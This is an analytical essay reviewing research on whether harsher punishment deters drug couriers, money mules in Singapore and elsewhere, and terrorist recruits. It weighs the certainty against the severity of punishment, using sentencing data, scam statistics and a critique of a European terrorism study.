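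The California couriers seem to have been better informed, plausibly because they were driving across a land border where thousands of others did the same work, so going rates and stories about sentences could spread. A woman on her only trip from South America to London has no other couriers to learn from. In *From King/Queen Pin to Mule*, a review of research on couriers, Cruz, Simas-Santos and colleagues (2025) find that most have no criminal record and that recruiters often insist on this to avoid suspicion. Couriers without a record presumably also have less experience of the courts.

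### Couriers under pressure

Coercion also interferes with deterrence, because the courier may believe that refusing is more dangerous than going. Researchers differ on how common coercion is. Fleetwood describes recruitment through threats as rare, and debt and poverty as much more common. Some people in her research expected no payment because they were carrying drugs to clear their own or a relative's debt. Yet in an earlier article, she, Radcliffe and Stevens wrote that traffickers commonly use coercion and violent intimidation to control couriers.

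Couriers can be both willing and coerced if the threats tend to come after they have agreed. Some women in the English interviews had gone willingly, then found that their passports had disappeared, that a chaperone was travelling with them, or that their families would suffer if they backed out. By then, a courier who has second thoughts faces threats from both the recruiter and the law, and the recruiter's is often more immediate and more certain. If she has already committed an offence, a heavier sentence also makes it riskier for her to go to the police.

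English courts now record claims of pressure or coercion. According to Fleetwood and colleagues, judges noted one or the other in 28 per cent of cases in 2012 and 2013 where people in a "lesser" role received four years or less for importing the most serious drugs. The claims usually rest on the courier's word alone, so the figure measures how often judges accepted them. The share is still large enough that a theory of deterrence should account for it.

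### Prisoners who expected to be caught

Ignorance and coercion explain little of why a group of prisoners in Jakarta broke the law. *Dealing with Punishment* (Hoyle, 2022) reports interviews with 57 Indonesian men, most of them serving eight to twelve years for drug crimes. Campaigners against the death penalty commissioned the study from Carolyn Hoyle, an Oxford criminologist. Most of the men were minor sellers, though some had worked as couriers.

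None of the offenders said that anyone had forced him. Fifty-nine per cent knew the relevant drug laws and 31 per cent did not. Forty-seven per cent said that arrest had seemed very likely when they decided to offend, and another 26 per cent said it had seemed likely. Four in five had worried about being caught and sent to prison. Nearly half had previous convictions, which means many of them knew what an Indonesian prison was like.

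Money was the motive for 84 per cent of the couriers, and more than half wanted to help someone else, usually family. One man spent a week looking for legal work before he accepted. But a third decided in less than an hour, which left little time to weigh the decision. Several had expected a lighter punishment than they got. One thought he could bribe his way down to about two years, while another had calculated eight years exactly.

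Previous punishment may even have made offending more attractive. Defence lawyers told the researchers that many Indonesian employers ask applicants for a police certificate showing a clean record. A man with a conviction has fewer legal job options, so the next offer from a dealer is worth more to him.

Hoyle goes slightly too far in concluding that deterrence theory does not seem to explain these men's choices. In Becker's version of the theory, a person who fully understands the risk will still offend if he needs the money enough. The men also responded to risk, as 90 per cent said they had taken precautions against arrest. The interviews do, however, count against the hope that people will stop offending once they understand the danger.

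Interviewing only prisoners leaves out anyone whom the same fears deterred. Prison officers also chose whom the researchers could approach, and prisoners may remember their arrest as more predictable than it seemed at the time. The study had no comparison group, but Hoyle planned a larger study that would include about a hundred people from similar backgrounds who had not gone to prison.

### The death penalty

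If severe punishment could make up for the other weaknesses in deterrence, it should do so where traffickers face execution. Indonesia and Singapore use the death penalty for trafficking and defend it as a deterrent. The Jakarta interviews do not directly test that claim. The researchers asked to meet prisoners sentenced to death, but the prison provided none, so they dropped their questions about execution.

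Hoyle knew of no earlier study of whether the death penalty deters drug crime. Nearly all the research concerns murder, mostly in the United States, and a 2012 review of the US research, co-edited by Nagin, found no sound basis for claims of deterrence. Cullen and Hoyle (2025) write in *The role of socioeconomic factors in Indonesia's punitive drug policy regime* that Indonesia's drug trade has continued to flourish despite long sentences and executions. The penalties may still have had some effect, because the trade might have grown even faster without them.

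Singapore's government relies partly on surveys as evidence that the death penalty deters drug trafficking. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Large Majority of People in the Region Agree That Singapore's Strict Laws* (2025) reports an online survey of 12,000 people in six cities that send many visitors to Singapore. About 84 per cent believed that the death penalty deters people from trafficking substantial amounts of drugs into the country, and 82.5 per cent thought it did so better than life imprisonment. The ministry's *Research Findings on Attitudes towards the Death Penalty in Singapore* reports an earlier survey of Singapore residents, in which 83 per cent agreed that the death penalty deters trafficking.

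These surveys measure what people believe about others' behaviour. Most respondents would presumably never smuggle drugs under any law, so their confidence is weak evidence about the few who might. Some of the Jakarta prisoners' relatives believed much the same and warned the men about prison, and in a few cases about execution, but the men went ahead.

The surveys are more useful on awareness of the penalty, which deterrence does require. About 87 per cent of the people surveyed in the six cities knew that trafficking a substantial amount of drugs into Singapore can bring a death sentence, which makes ignorance of the law a poor explanation for most trafficking there. But about 1,600 of the 12,000 respondents did not know. A recruiter needs only a handful of people, and can lie about what is in the bag to those who do know the law.

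The smaller loads that traffickers carried in Singapore after 1990 are better evidence than this. Shanmugam, the minister who cited those figures, has also described a trafficker who knew that a small amount meant prison and a larger one could mean death. According to Hands Off Cain, the man stayed below the threshold. He plainly weighed the risk, but he continued trafficking.

Sometimes someone other than the courier weighs the risk. In California, an unusual number of methamphetamine loads weighed just under half a kilogram, which was the threshold for the ten-year mandatory minimum. There was little sign of this pattern for cocaine or marijuana. If Fleetwood is right that investors decide what couriers carry, some of these lighter loads reflect the investors' calculation. Investors will not serve the sentence, but they may find it hard or expensive to hire someone who will risk it.

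### After England and Wales cut sentences

A more lenient guideline followed the Sentencing Advisory Panel's 2010 advice and took effect in England and Wales in February 2012. Judges had to decide whether an importer's role was leading, significant or lesser, and could consider pressure, exploitation and a mistaken belief about which drug the importer was carrying.

The sentence still depended heavily on the weight of the drugs. For someone in a lesser role, the starting point was eight years for about five kilograms of cocaine or heroin and four and a half years for about 150 grams. For a leader, the starting point for about five kilograms was 14 years.

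If long sentences had been holding couriers back, shorter ones should have brought more of them. Fleetwood gives the yearly figures for people sentenced for importing Class A drugs, the most serious category, which includes cocaine and heroin:

| Year | People sentenced | Average prison sentence (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 539 | 90.7 |
| 2010 | 406 | 86.2 |
| 2011 | 436 | 90.5 |
| 2012 | 345 | 72.3 |
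| 2013 | 287 | 85.2 |

The number fell by about a third between 2011 and 2013, but the decline was already under way before the guideline, so the guideline should not be credited with it. Across all drugs, Fleetwood and colleagues count 1,654 people sentenced for importing or exporting in 2002 and 458 in 2013. They link the long fall in Class A cases to a fall in seizures at the border. Fewer seizures could mean fewer couriers, less searching or a switch to other routes.

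The figures are a poor test in other ways. They include organisers and people smuggling for themselves, and judges placed only about half of importers in the lesser role. Some of those sentenced in 2012 must have travelled before the guideline took effect. Couriers could respond to the change only if they or their recruiters had heard of it, and a woman in Brazil or South Africa who did not know how long British sentences were before the change would be unlikely to notice that they had become shorter.

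The first two years provide no evidence that leniency brought the feared rush of couriers, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in numbers like these. The result fits the interviews, in which the English prisoners had barely considered the length of the sentence. It is harder to reconcile with the California pay data, unless British couriers are recruited from people who know less about the risk.

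### What the recruiter pays

If the California figures are accurate and Congress adds a year to the sentence for cocaine, informed couriers would ask for about $1,200 more per trip. In a sample of cases that Bjerk and Mason matched to national sentencing records, couriers with little or no criminal history carried loads worth about $54,000 on average at American prices. The extra pay would be about 2 per cent of that. For cocaine the share is probably smaller, because the average includes marijuana, which is worth much less per kilogram.

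Some smuggling may stop at that price, particularly of small loads with thin profits, but most would presumably continue. The trade was already paying couriers to risk several years in prison, and Bjerk and Mason estimate that more than nine couriers in ten got through. They argue that enforcement raises the cartels' labour costs, and it does, but a cost that small is not much of an obstacle.

In the simple calculation above, doubling the chance of capture raises the courier's price by as much as doubling the sentence does, but it also doubles the number of loads the recruiter loses. With a $54,000 load, raising the chance from 7.5 to 15 per cent would cost him about another $4,000 a trip in seized drugs, on top of the courier's higher pay. This is a high estimate, because he can replace the drugs for less in Mexico. Checking twice as many cars would also be expensive for the government and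 would delay everyone else at the border.

Recruiters can also avoid paying more when sentences get longer by using people who don't know the risk. A courier who thinks she is carrying a friend's suitcase may want a free holiday or a fee for her trouble, but a longer sentence won't lead her to ask for more, as it would an informed courier. Deceiving her takes time, and she may grow suspicious and tell someone. Still, each year added to the sentence increases what the recruiter saves by using her instead of an informed courier.

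## Whether harsher punishment reduces the supply of money mules

The California study could only compare couriers carrying different loads, because no legislature had lengthened sentences for just one group of couriers. Singapore has come closer to such an experiment with money mules. Between February 2024 and December 2025, it created offences for careless account holders, made detention the normal sentence for mules, and then allowed judges to sentence them to caning. If harsher punishment makes mules scarce, the scams that depend on them should become rarer or less profitable.

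### Why a fraudster needs mules

Someone who has stolen a bank password can't safely send the money to himself, because the bank can trace and reverse the transfer. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) explains how a mule solves this problem. The thief sends, say, $100 from the victim's account to the mule's. The mule keeps $10 as commission and forwards $90 by an irreversible method, such as a wire transfer abroad. When the victim complains, the bank refunds him, as American rules require, and takes the $100 back from the mule. The mule has then lost $90, so the thief has in effect robbed the mule. If the mule has no savings, the mule's bank may bear the loss.

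Florêncio and Herley concluded that the supply of mules, not of stolen passwords, limited the amount of fraud. Their main evidence was that access to a bank account sold for only about 5 per cent of the money in it. Nobody would sell access so cheaply if thieves could easily empty accounts. If mules were the limit, preventing a few password thefts would not reduce fraud, because thieves already had more passwords than they could use, but every lost mule would hurt them.

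This is probably the best argument that a recruiter can't cheaply make up for lost proxies. But the evidence from prices is indirect, because the low price of stolen passwords also fits Florêncio and Herley's earlier explanation that sellers so often cheated their buyers.

Their argument also concerns American banks around 2010, when the typical victim had not authorised the payment. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports that victims made the transfers themselves in about four fifths of the scams reported in Singapore in the first half of 2026. Scammers still need somebody to receive that money and move it on before the police freeze it. However, about 16 per cent of the money lost came from victims' own cryptocurrency accounts or wallets, so some scams may not need a mule's bank account.

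### Singapore's new penalties

Singapore's Parliament amended the money-laundering law in 2023, and the changes took effect on 8 February 2024. The Star's *More than 230 money mules charged under new Singapore sentencing guidelines* (2025) describes two new offences. A mule who knows or has some idea that crime is involved commits rash laundering and can go to prison for up to five years. A mule who misses warning signs that an ordinary, reasonable person would have spotted commits negligent laundering, which carries up to three years. Handing over a login to Singpass, the national digital identity system, to help someone commit an offence also carries up to three years.

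On 21 August 2024, Singapore's Sentencing Advisory Panel issued guidelines recommending at least six months in prison for mules who might previously have paid a fine. Prosecutors charged about 230 mules under the guidelines between August 2024 and March 2025. All the adults went to prison for at least six months, and those under 21 went to reformative training, a form of detention with counselling and foot drill.

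One of the 230 was a 23-year-old man who had sold control of his bank account to a stranger for S$900. He then answered an advertisement on Telegram, opened four more accounts and handed those over too. About S$487,000 from scams passed through the five accounts, and he earned S$5,200 in total. A court sentenced him to 19 and a half months in prison and fined him S$5,200.

On 4 November 2025, parliament passed the caning law that Sim had defended as a way to cripple the supply of accounts, SIM cards and logins. Since 30 December 2025, judges have been able to order up to 12 strokes for mules. Caning is mandatory for scammers and for members and recruiters of scam syndicates, who face 6 to 24 strokes.

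Four months later, a court passed the first such sentence on a mule. The Singapore Police Force's *First Money Mule To Be Caned For Involvement In Investment Scam* (2026) identifies him as Yap Ching Gun, a 23-year-old Malaysian. A stranger had recruited him on Telegram to collect cash from an elderly victim, and he passed the money, about S$8,200, to another stranger. He received seven months in prison and one stroke of the cane.

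By mid-2026, the people sentenced to caning under the new law had received between one and three strokes and an average of 26 months in prison. They were presumably all mules, since the minimum for scammers and recruiters is six strokes. The police acknowledge that most of the people running the scams are overseas.

### What happened to scams

The number of scams did fall. The table uses the 2026 brief and the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. Each second-half figure is the annual total minus the first-half figure.

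| Period | Scam cases | Losses (S$ million) | Change in penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 26,563 | 522.4 | New laundering offences in force from February |
| July to December 2024 | 24,938 | 590.0 | Prison guidelines from August |
| January to June 2025 | 19,644 | 500.2 | None |
| July to December 2025 | 17,664 | 412.9 | Caning law passed in November |
| January to June 2026 | 16,821 | 410.6 | Caning available throughout |

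The subtraction is approximate because the police revise their counts slightly. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025), for example, lists 19,665 cases for the first half of that year. The revisions are too small to affect the argument.

The police report that cases fell by 14.4 per cent between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. About 70 per cent of that decline had happened by the second half of 2025, almost entirely before anyone could be caned. In the next half-year, after caning became available, cases fell by another 5 per cent, the smallest fall in the table, and losses hardly changed.

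This is an early and rather unfair test of caning. Nobody received the new sentence until the end of April, so for the first four months would-be mules could have heard of the law but not of anyone punished under it. Some of the accounts that scammers used in early 2026 may also have changed hands before the law took effect.

The timing fits the prison guidelines better. Cases fell by 21 per cent between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, just as courts began sending every adult mule to prison. The constraint view predicts this fall, but new rules for online platforms could also explain it. In June 2024 the government began requiring Meta, Telegram, WeChat and the marketplace Carousell to act against scams on their services. In 2025, cases involving online services covered by such rules fell by 36.5 per cent, while scam cases overall fell by 27.6 per cent. The police credit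 a mixture of measures, including public education and restrictions on the accounts of known mules.

The kinds of scam that survive might help distinguish between these explanations. If recruiters were short of accounts, we would expect them to save those they had for the most lucrative frauds and give up the small ones. Something like this happened in 2025, when online shopping scams, which take little from each victim, fell by 42.5 per cent, while scams by people posing as officials, which take much larger sums, more than doubled.

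The pattern reversed in the first half of 2026, when online shopping scams rose by 19.3 per cent from a year earlier and the median loss across all scams fell from S$1,682 to S$1,350. A growing shortage of mules should have had the opposite effect. This test is rough, because a dishonest seller of trading cards may use his own bank account instead of a mule's, but it does not support the idea that caning made mules scarcer.

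### What the police figures leave out

The number of mules would be more direct evidence than the number of scams, but charges don't reliably measure it. Police in Singapore charged more than 660 scammers and mules in 2024, according to Asia News Network's *Scam victims in Singapore lose record $1.1 billion in 2024*. They charged more than 940 in 2025, an increase of about 40 per cent in a year when scams fell by more than a quarter. The increase probably reflects greater police effort and new offences that made cases easier to prove, rather than growth in the number of mules.

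The results of individual police operations vary even more. *Police investigate 579 Scammers And Money Mules* (2026) covers 2 to 15 July, and *Police investigate 255 Scammers And Money Mules* (2026) covers the following two weeks. The number of people investigated fell by more than half between the two operations, but the number of mules in Singapore cannot have halved that quickly.

These counts also combine mules with scammers, and they miss accounts that nobody has reported. In one trial, the police gave banks a list of accounts linked to scams, and for every account on the list the banks found at least one more that the police hadn't known about.

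The low proportion of suspects charged may matter more for deterrence. The police charged only about one person for every seven they investigated in 2025, and about one for every six in the first half of 2026. Some of the rest may face charges later, and others may have done nothing wrong. But if certainty deters more than severity, as most criminologists think, the threat of caning may not do much to deter a mule who hears that many people walk away without charges.

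Recruiters could also look for people exempt from the new penalties. Singapore doesn't cane women, or men over 50. Women made up 29 per cent of the people investigated in a December 2025 operation described in *Police investigate 143 Scammers And Money Mules* (2025), and 38 and 33 per cent in the two July operations. Three operations are far too few to establish a trend, but if caning frightens young men, a shift towards women is worth looking for.

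A shift to minors would be harder to detect. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, told parliament in 2024 that the police don't track mules' ages, though a good number are young.

Syndicates could also replace local mules with foreigners. The police brief for 2025 warned that they were using "local mules", and the one for early 2026 refers to "local and foreign mules", though the change of wording may mean nothing. Yap's case shows how a scam can work without a Singaporean account holder, and the police say that victims still hand over cash and valuables in person. A courier from abroad may know less about Singapore's penalties than a local student does, but he has to be in Singapore, which makes him easier to arrest than the holder of a foreign account.

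### Punishing people who should have known

The offence of negligent laundering can deter even account holders who don't know they are helping to launder money, because it gives them a reason to ask why anyone would pay S$1,500 for an account. Prosecutors also don't have to prove that a mule knew about the crime, so the offence can raise the chance of conviction as well as the penalty.

But harsher punishment can deter account holders only if they know that the offence exists. Wong and Tan (2025), in *Give your bank account and get $1,500*, interviewed two young mules, whom they call Ethan and Kiran. Ethan was 16 when he sold three accounts between 2023 and 2024. A friend's contact promised him S$1,500 for each and told him there was no risk, and Ethan had not heard of mules being caught. More than S$100,000 in criminal proceeds went through his accounts. The contact never paid him, and a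 court later sentenced him to six months of reformative training.

Kiran was better informed. He came from a single-parent family and wanted to pay his own bills. So when he saw an offer of fast money in a student group chat, he sold two accounts for S$2,000. He suspected that he was breaking the law but was willing to risk prison. "I really needed the money, so I didn't think twice," he said.

Both told the reporters that knowing how severe the consequences were would have helped to stop them. This is plausible for Ethan, but Kiran had already considered prison and gone ahead, so it is less clear that the prospect of a longer sentence would have changed his mind. People who have been caught also have an obvious reason to say that a warning would have stopped them.

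*Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a British study for the Home Office, suggests that some mules don't think about the law at all. The research included a survey of 208 people who had indicated that they might move money for someone else. Fifty-three per cent had never heard the term "money muling" or didn't know what it meant. Ninety-nine respondents had acted as mules, and 80 per cent of the activities they reported were at the request of someone they knew, online or offline.

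The researchers also interviewed nine former mules, all of whom said they had not realised they were handling criminal money. They had judged the request by whether they trusted the person and felt safe, and had not considered whether it was legal. Nine people can't represent mules in general, especially since the study excluded anyone under prosecution and failed to find any knowing mules to interview. But their accounts do show that an offence of carelessness might matter little to someone doing a favour for a partner.

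Recruiters can take advantage of an offence based on negligence, because a mule who believes a story that would fool a reasonable person isn't negligent and has nothing to fear from the offence. A convincing job offer or a request from a friend is harder to recognise as suspicious than a crude advertisement offering cash for accounts. The offence therefore makes good deception more valuable to recruiters, as longer sentences for drug couriers do.

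The people most at risk of committing the offence are those who believe stories that others would see through, and many are young. In June 2025 a Singapore judge sentenced an 18-year-old who had given a friend two accounts for S$500, through which more than S$64,000 from scams had passed. The judge attributed the offence to "youthful folly and naivete" and ordered seven days' detention, community service and regular reporting instead of reformative training. The guidelines don't bind judges, but lawyers told Wong and Tan that judges rarely depart from them.

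One of those lawyers argued that anyone old enough to open a bank account is old enough to face the consequences of giving it away. Another replied that many young people don't understand what a scam-related offence is, and that teaching them would do more good. The second lawyer has the stronger argument about deterrence, since people can't be deterred by a rule they haven't heard of. A government can both teach people about the rule and enforce it, and Singapore's says it is doing so.

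Because the offence covers carelessness, it may also discourage more mules from reporting. Professionals told Jeffreson and colleagues that mules hesitate to come forward because they don't know whether the authorities will treat them as victims or offenders.

### Who answers a recruiter

How much a smaller supply of mules would hurt recruiters depends on how many people are willing and how easily recruiters can find them. Dutch criminologists have done most of the research on this.

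For *Understanding cybercrime involvement* (2022), Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt ran fake recruitment advertisements on Instagram for people aged 18 to 25. Each advertisement offered money for the use of a bank card. One version added that the reader would soon have a few thousand, another that other people had done it before, and a third that it was completely legal. Anyone who clicked saw a page explaining that the advertisement was part of an awareness campaign.

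One campaign was meant to show each user the advertisement only once. It reached 55,160 people, of whom 136 (0.25 per cent) clicked. In the other, Instagram's software targeted people likely to click and showed them the advertisement an average of about four times each. That campaign reached 37,803 people, of whom 770 (2.04 per cent) clicked. Repetition and better targeting together raised the response about eightfold.

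In the second campaign, 2.36 per cent clicked on the version promising thousands, 2.14 per cent on the one claiming legality, and 1.63 per cent on the one saying that others had done it before. The order was the same in the first campaign, but in both campaigns the difference between the top two could have been due to chance. The researchers could randomly assign postcodes, but not individuals, to the different versions, and Instagram decided which users in each postcode saw them.

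Clicking on an advertisement doesn't mean that someone would hand over a bank account. Some people may have clicked out of curiosity, and some clicks may have come from automated accounts. None of the advertisements mentioned punishment, so we can't tell from the experiment how many of the 906 people who clicked would have stayed away if they had expected to go to prison.

The claim that the work was legal was effective on ordinary young Instagram users, but real recruiters on the platform rarely make it. Bekkers and colleagues suggest that this is because a real recruiter's followers already know that the business is illegal. If so, the followers know enough for a threat of punishment to affect them, while people in the general public may believe a recruiter who tells them there is nothing to fear. Heavier sentences might then reduce the number of followers willing to become mules and lead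 recruiters to turn to the general public.

Most people who receive an offer seem to refuse it. Bekkers, Van Houten and Spithoven helped to survey more than 3,000 Dutch people aged 16 to 25. Almost 10 per cent said a recruiter had approached them, and less than 1 per cent admitted having been a mule. Awareness of the risks was low. *The involvement mechanisms of cybercrime* (Bekkers, Spithoven and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 2,243 people who finished the questionnaire. Recruiters had approached 166 of them, and 11 had been mules, so roughly one in fifteen of those approached had agreed. The true share may be higher, because people are reluctant to admit a crime and the students who distributed the survey reached too many well-educated people like themselves.

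The survey can't show whether fear of punishment explains the refusals, since 11 mules are too few to compare with everyone else. It does show that people who thought mules were likely to be caught were about as likely to have been approached as people who didn't. Recruiters who worked face to face tended to approach men, people in large cities and the unemployed, but online recruiters were much less choosy. They may not need to be, because they can send the same offer to thousands of people and wait for replies from those who are unafraid or don't understand the danger.

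Police files suggest that mules take part for very different reasons. *Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention* (Leukfeldt and Kleemans, 2019) examines 112 statements by mules from 14 Dutch investigations. Some said they hadn't known they were committing a crime, while others found it normal for criminals in their neighbourhood to ask for their bank details, sometimes every day. All of them were talking to the police, so some of the claims of ignorance may be false. The 15 closed investigations in *Recruiting co-offenders for financial cybercrime* (Bekkers, Leukfeldt and Kleemans, 2024) include mules whom criminals paid, mules whom they deceived or possibly threatened, and people who approached the criminals themselves. A longer sentence has the best chance of deterring that last group, because they deliberately choose to take part.

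### The price of an account

The second campaign in the Instagram study cost €5.95 per click, which gives a rough idea of what a recruiter would spend on advertising to replace a mule. If, for illustration, one in fifty people who clicked handed over an account, advertising would cost about €300 per mule. The recruiter would also have to spend time on the other 49 and avoid being reported, but €300 is still tiny compared with the S$487,000 that passed through the 23-year-old's five accounts.

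His pay was small too, at about 1 per cent of that money. If harsher sentences led mules like him to demand three times as much, the scammers would give up roughly another 2 per cent. Similarly, in the cocaine trade, an extra year on the courier's sentence adds little to the cost of a load. A scammer would probably lose more if the bank froze the account a day earlier.

Recruiters can also try to rely less on willing account holders. *Recruiting money mules*, the dissertation of Luuk Bekkers, who led much of the Dutch research, found that criminals now seek out people's identity cards to open accounts themselves. VU Amsterdam's *How youth become money mules* (2025) reports that criminals have also moved towards foreign bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. A shortage of domestic mules is therefore less of an obstacle than it was when Florêncio and Herley wrote, though somebody still has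 to supply the card or the account.

A rise in the price of an account would be the clearest sign that Singapore's laws had frightened mules. But the prices that Wong and Tan and The Star report all predate the caning law and range from S$250 to S$1,500 per account, so they aren't much of a baseline. Some are also only promises. Ethan's contact offered S$1,500 and paid nothing, and a recruiter who doesn't pay can just as easily offer S$3,000.

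## Whether punishment deters terrorist recruits and lone actors

Drug couriers and money mules mostly want money, so a recruiter can offer them more when they fear prison. Some terrorist recruits act for a cause and ask for no pay, and many people conclude that threats of punishment don't deter them. The same doubt applies to lone actors, who plan or carry out political violence without belonging to an organised cell. If the doubt is justified, a recruiter who can convince people of a cause doesn't need to pay them for the risk or lie to them about the law.

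Researchers know much less about whether punishment deters terrorist recruits and lone actors than about whether it deters ordinary criminals. NSI (2024), an American research firm, notes that scholars of international relations have studied deterrence since the 1940s, but that work on deterring terrorism began only just over two decades ago.

### Whether convinced people weigh the risk

The argument that punishment can't deter the convinced goes roughly like this:

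1. A threat works by taking away more than the crime is worth to the offender.
2. A burglar wants to enjoy the money, and he can't do that in prison.
3. A terrorist wants his side to win or his enemy to suffer, and that can happen whether or not he is in prison.
4. Prison therefore takes away little of what he wants, and a longer sentence takes away only slightly more.

A calm person could reason the same way. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the claim, added by some people, that terrorists are fanatics who don't calculate at all.

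Critics reply that most terrorists try hard to avoid capture. Suicide attacks are a small part of terrorism, and many attackers in Western countries have planned in detail how to survive. Attacks also tend to become rarer when governments make them harder to carry out. A recruiter may care deeply about his own freedom while asking others to give up theirs. Osama bin Laden, for example, hid for almost ten years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which 19 of his recruits died.

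All this shows that terrorists plan, but it is weaker evidence that they fear punishment. An attacker may hide from the police only because an arrest would ruin the attack, in which case he would hide just as carefully if the penalty were two years instead of thirty. Theorists distinguish deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial, which means persuading people that the attempt will fail. Concrete barriers around a market can deter an attacker who doesn't mind prison but doesn't want to fail. To find out whether the prison sentence also deters attackers, researchers have to compare places or periods in which sentences differed.

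### A study of 28 European countries

In *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism*, Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues (2023) tested whether arrests, charges, convictions and average sentences in one year predicted terrorist attacks in the next. They used figures for 28 European countries from 2006 to 2021, taken from the annual terrorism reports of Europol, the EU's police agency.

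One study reported fewer attacks after arrests and convictions became more likely, and slightly more after the rate of charges rose. Longer sentences were not followed by fewer attacks, and some of its models linked them to more.

The reported effect of arrests was small. A 1 per cent rise in the arrest rate went with an estimated 0.017 per cent fall in terrorism the following year, so doubling the arrest rate would have cut terrorism by less than 2 per cent. The study still mattered because it compared the effects of the chance and the length of punishment in the same data. The result also agreed with what Nagin and others had found for ordinary crime.

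The result doesn't hold up. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*, tried to reproduce it from Wolfowicz and colleagues' published data and found serious errors in the data.

The main outcome was supposed to be each country's number of attacks per 100,000 people, after a transformation called the inverse hyperbolic sine. For an attack rate *x*, the transformed value is:

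ln(*x* + √(*x*² + 1))

When *x* is zero, this is the logarithm of 1, which is zero, so a country without attacks should always score zero. But 305 of the 420 country-years (one country in one year) in the data had no attacks, and for those the variable took 292 different values, all above zero. Nine countries, including Estonia and Malta, had no attacks in the entire period, yet their scores changed from year to year. The variable therefore did not measure the rate of terrorism, and across the whole dataset its scores tended to be slightly lower where attacks were more frequent.

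The arrest rate had a different problem. Wolfowicz and colleagues treated arrests divided by attacks as the probability of arrest. Nobody can calculate this ratio for a year without attacks, and in other years it usually exceeds 100 per cent, because an attack can have several participants and police may arrest people for attacks in earlier years. Belgium's was 16,600 per cent in 2018. Fortune (2026) reports that Europol counted 486 arrests and 45 attacks in the EU in 2025, or nearly eleven arrests per attack.

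Wolfowicz and colleagues also seem to have filled gaps in the data with zeros without saying so. The average sentence in their dataset is zero in 240 of the 420 country-years, although Europol never reported an average of zero for any country. Luxembourg, for example, has an average sentence of zero and had no attacks in the period. Countries with nobody to sentence usually have no attacks the next year either, so the zeros make sentences and attacks look more closely related than they are. The dataset also lists zero terrorism arrests for Britain in 2021, when it had left the EU and Europol no longer covered it, although British police arrested 169 people for terrorism-related offences that year.

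Without the invented zeros, at most 180 of the 420 observations are usable. When Fitzgerald tried to reproduce the published estimates, his figures were at least 77.7 per cent smaller. He also ran a version of the analysis with real attack rates and only the usable observations, and none of the four measures had a statistically significant effect. Charges came closest, with a *p*-value of 0.043, but that rose to 0.171 once he allowed for testing four measures at once.

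In Fitzgerald's version, arrests and convictions were still associated with fewer attacks, but the estimates were so imprecise that chance could easily explain them. These results therefore don't show that arrests fail to deter terrorists.

*Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, published Fitzgerald's critique in February 2026, according to RePEc's index of his work. Two of the original authors had answered some of his questions in 2024 but not explained how they built the attack variable. They do not appear to have published a reply. The Hebrew University's research database lists the original article without a correction or retraction, though it might not record one.

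The study was the most direct support for the claim that the certainty of punishment deters terrorists and its severity doesn't. Opponents of long sentences for terrorism can no longer cite it as evidence that sentence length makes no difference, and police chiefs can no longer cite it as evidence that arrests work. Both can still cite research on ordinary crime, but only by assuming that terrorists respond to punishment as other offenders do, which is the point in dispute.

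### Arrests and prison in Israel

Israel has had enough attacks for researchers to study them month by month. *Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks?* (2025) uses 177 months of data from 2009 to 2023. Its method, vector autoregression, predicts each of several quantities from the earlier values of all of them. This helps separate the effect of imprisonment on attacks from the effect of attacks on imprisonment.

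More incarceration went with fewer attacks, and so did more injuries inflicted on attackers. "Neutralization", which apparently means killing them, had no significant effect.

The study describes incarceration as a deterrent, but incapacitation alone could explain the fall in attacks, without anyone being afraid of prison. The finding on killings is puzzling under either explanation, because killing attackers incapacitates them at least as much as jailing them does, and anyone who fears prison should also fear death. Anger at the killings may have produced new attackers and cancelled out the benefit, or the effect may have been too small to detect.

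Earlier research on suicide bombings makes incapacitation look more important than deterrence. Kaplan and colleagues (2006) found that suicide bombings in Israel became less likely when arrests increased. A man who intends to die in an attack has little reason to worry about the sentence for it, so a simpler explanation is that the police were catching bombers, bomb-makers and drivers. Fear of prison may also have deterred some of the helpers, but the study can't separate that effect from the effect of locking people up.

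Le Vine and Salert (1996) studied attacks outside Israel by the Palestine Liberation Organization and found that higher arrest rates had a small deterrent effect. Their data included only 11 to 17 arrests a year. Arresting a few experienced people could also have reduced attacks by disrupting the organisation, without deterring its other members.

Sentence length has received even less attention. Hasisi, Weisburd and colleagues (2020) followed people convicted of terrorism offences in Israel and found that those with longer sentences were less likely to commit such offences again. Incapacitation is a less obvious explanation here, because the study measured later offending. But people who serve longer sentences are older when they get out, and judges don't choose sentence lengths at random. The study also didn't test whether longer sentences deter other people. A recruiter who uses each person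 only once has little reason to care whether that person would reoffend ten years later.

### Backlash

Punishment can also increase terrorism. The criminologist Gary LaFree said in Insurance Journal's *Study Questions Effectiveness of Efforts to Deter Terrorism* (2006) that "deterrence by itself hasn't worked very well in practice," and warned that government attempts at deterrence can provoke reprisals and start a cycle of violence.

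LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) examined six British measures in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992, including a curfew, imprisonment without trial and the killing of suspected members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). They estimated whether each one hastened or delayed new attacks. Overall, the results fitted backlash better than deterrence. The exception was Operation Motorman in 1972, when thousands of soldiers moved into IRA-controlled areas and the risk of new attacks fell.

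Several of these measures killed or detained suspects, so they should have prevented some attacks through incapacitation alone. Where attacks increased anyway, the backlash must have outweighed both incapacitation and any deterrence. Motorman's success is poor evidence that punishment works, because the soldiers made it harder for the IRA to operate, much as police on a street corner make it harder to rob someone there.

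The backlash probably arose because such measures also hit people who had done nothing wrong. A threat of punishment gives someone a reason to stay out of trouble only if doing so keeps him safe. If soldiers may detain him either way, he has less to lose by joining and a new grievance. Sentences imposed after a fair trial have this defect to a lesser degree, if at all. Northern Ireland is therefore much stronger evidence against mass detention than against twenty-year sentences for convicted bombers.

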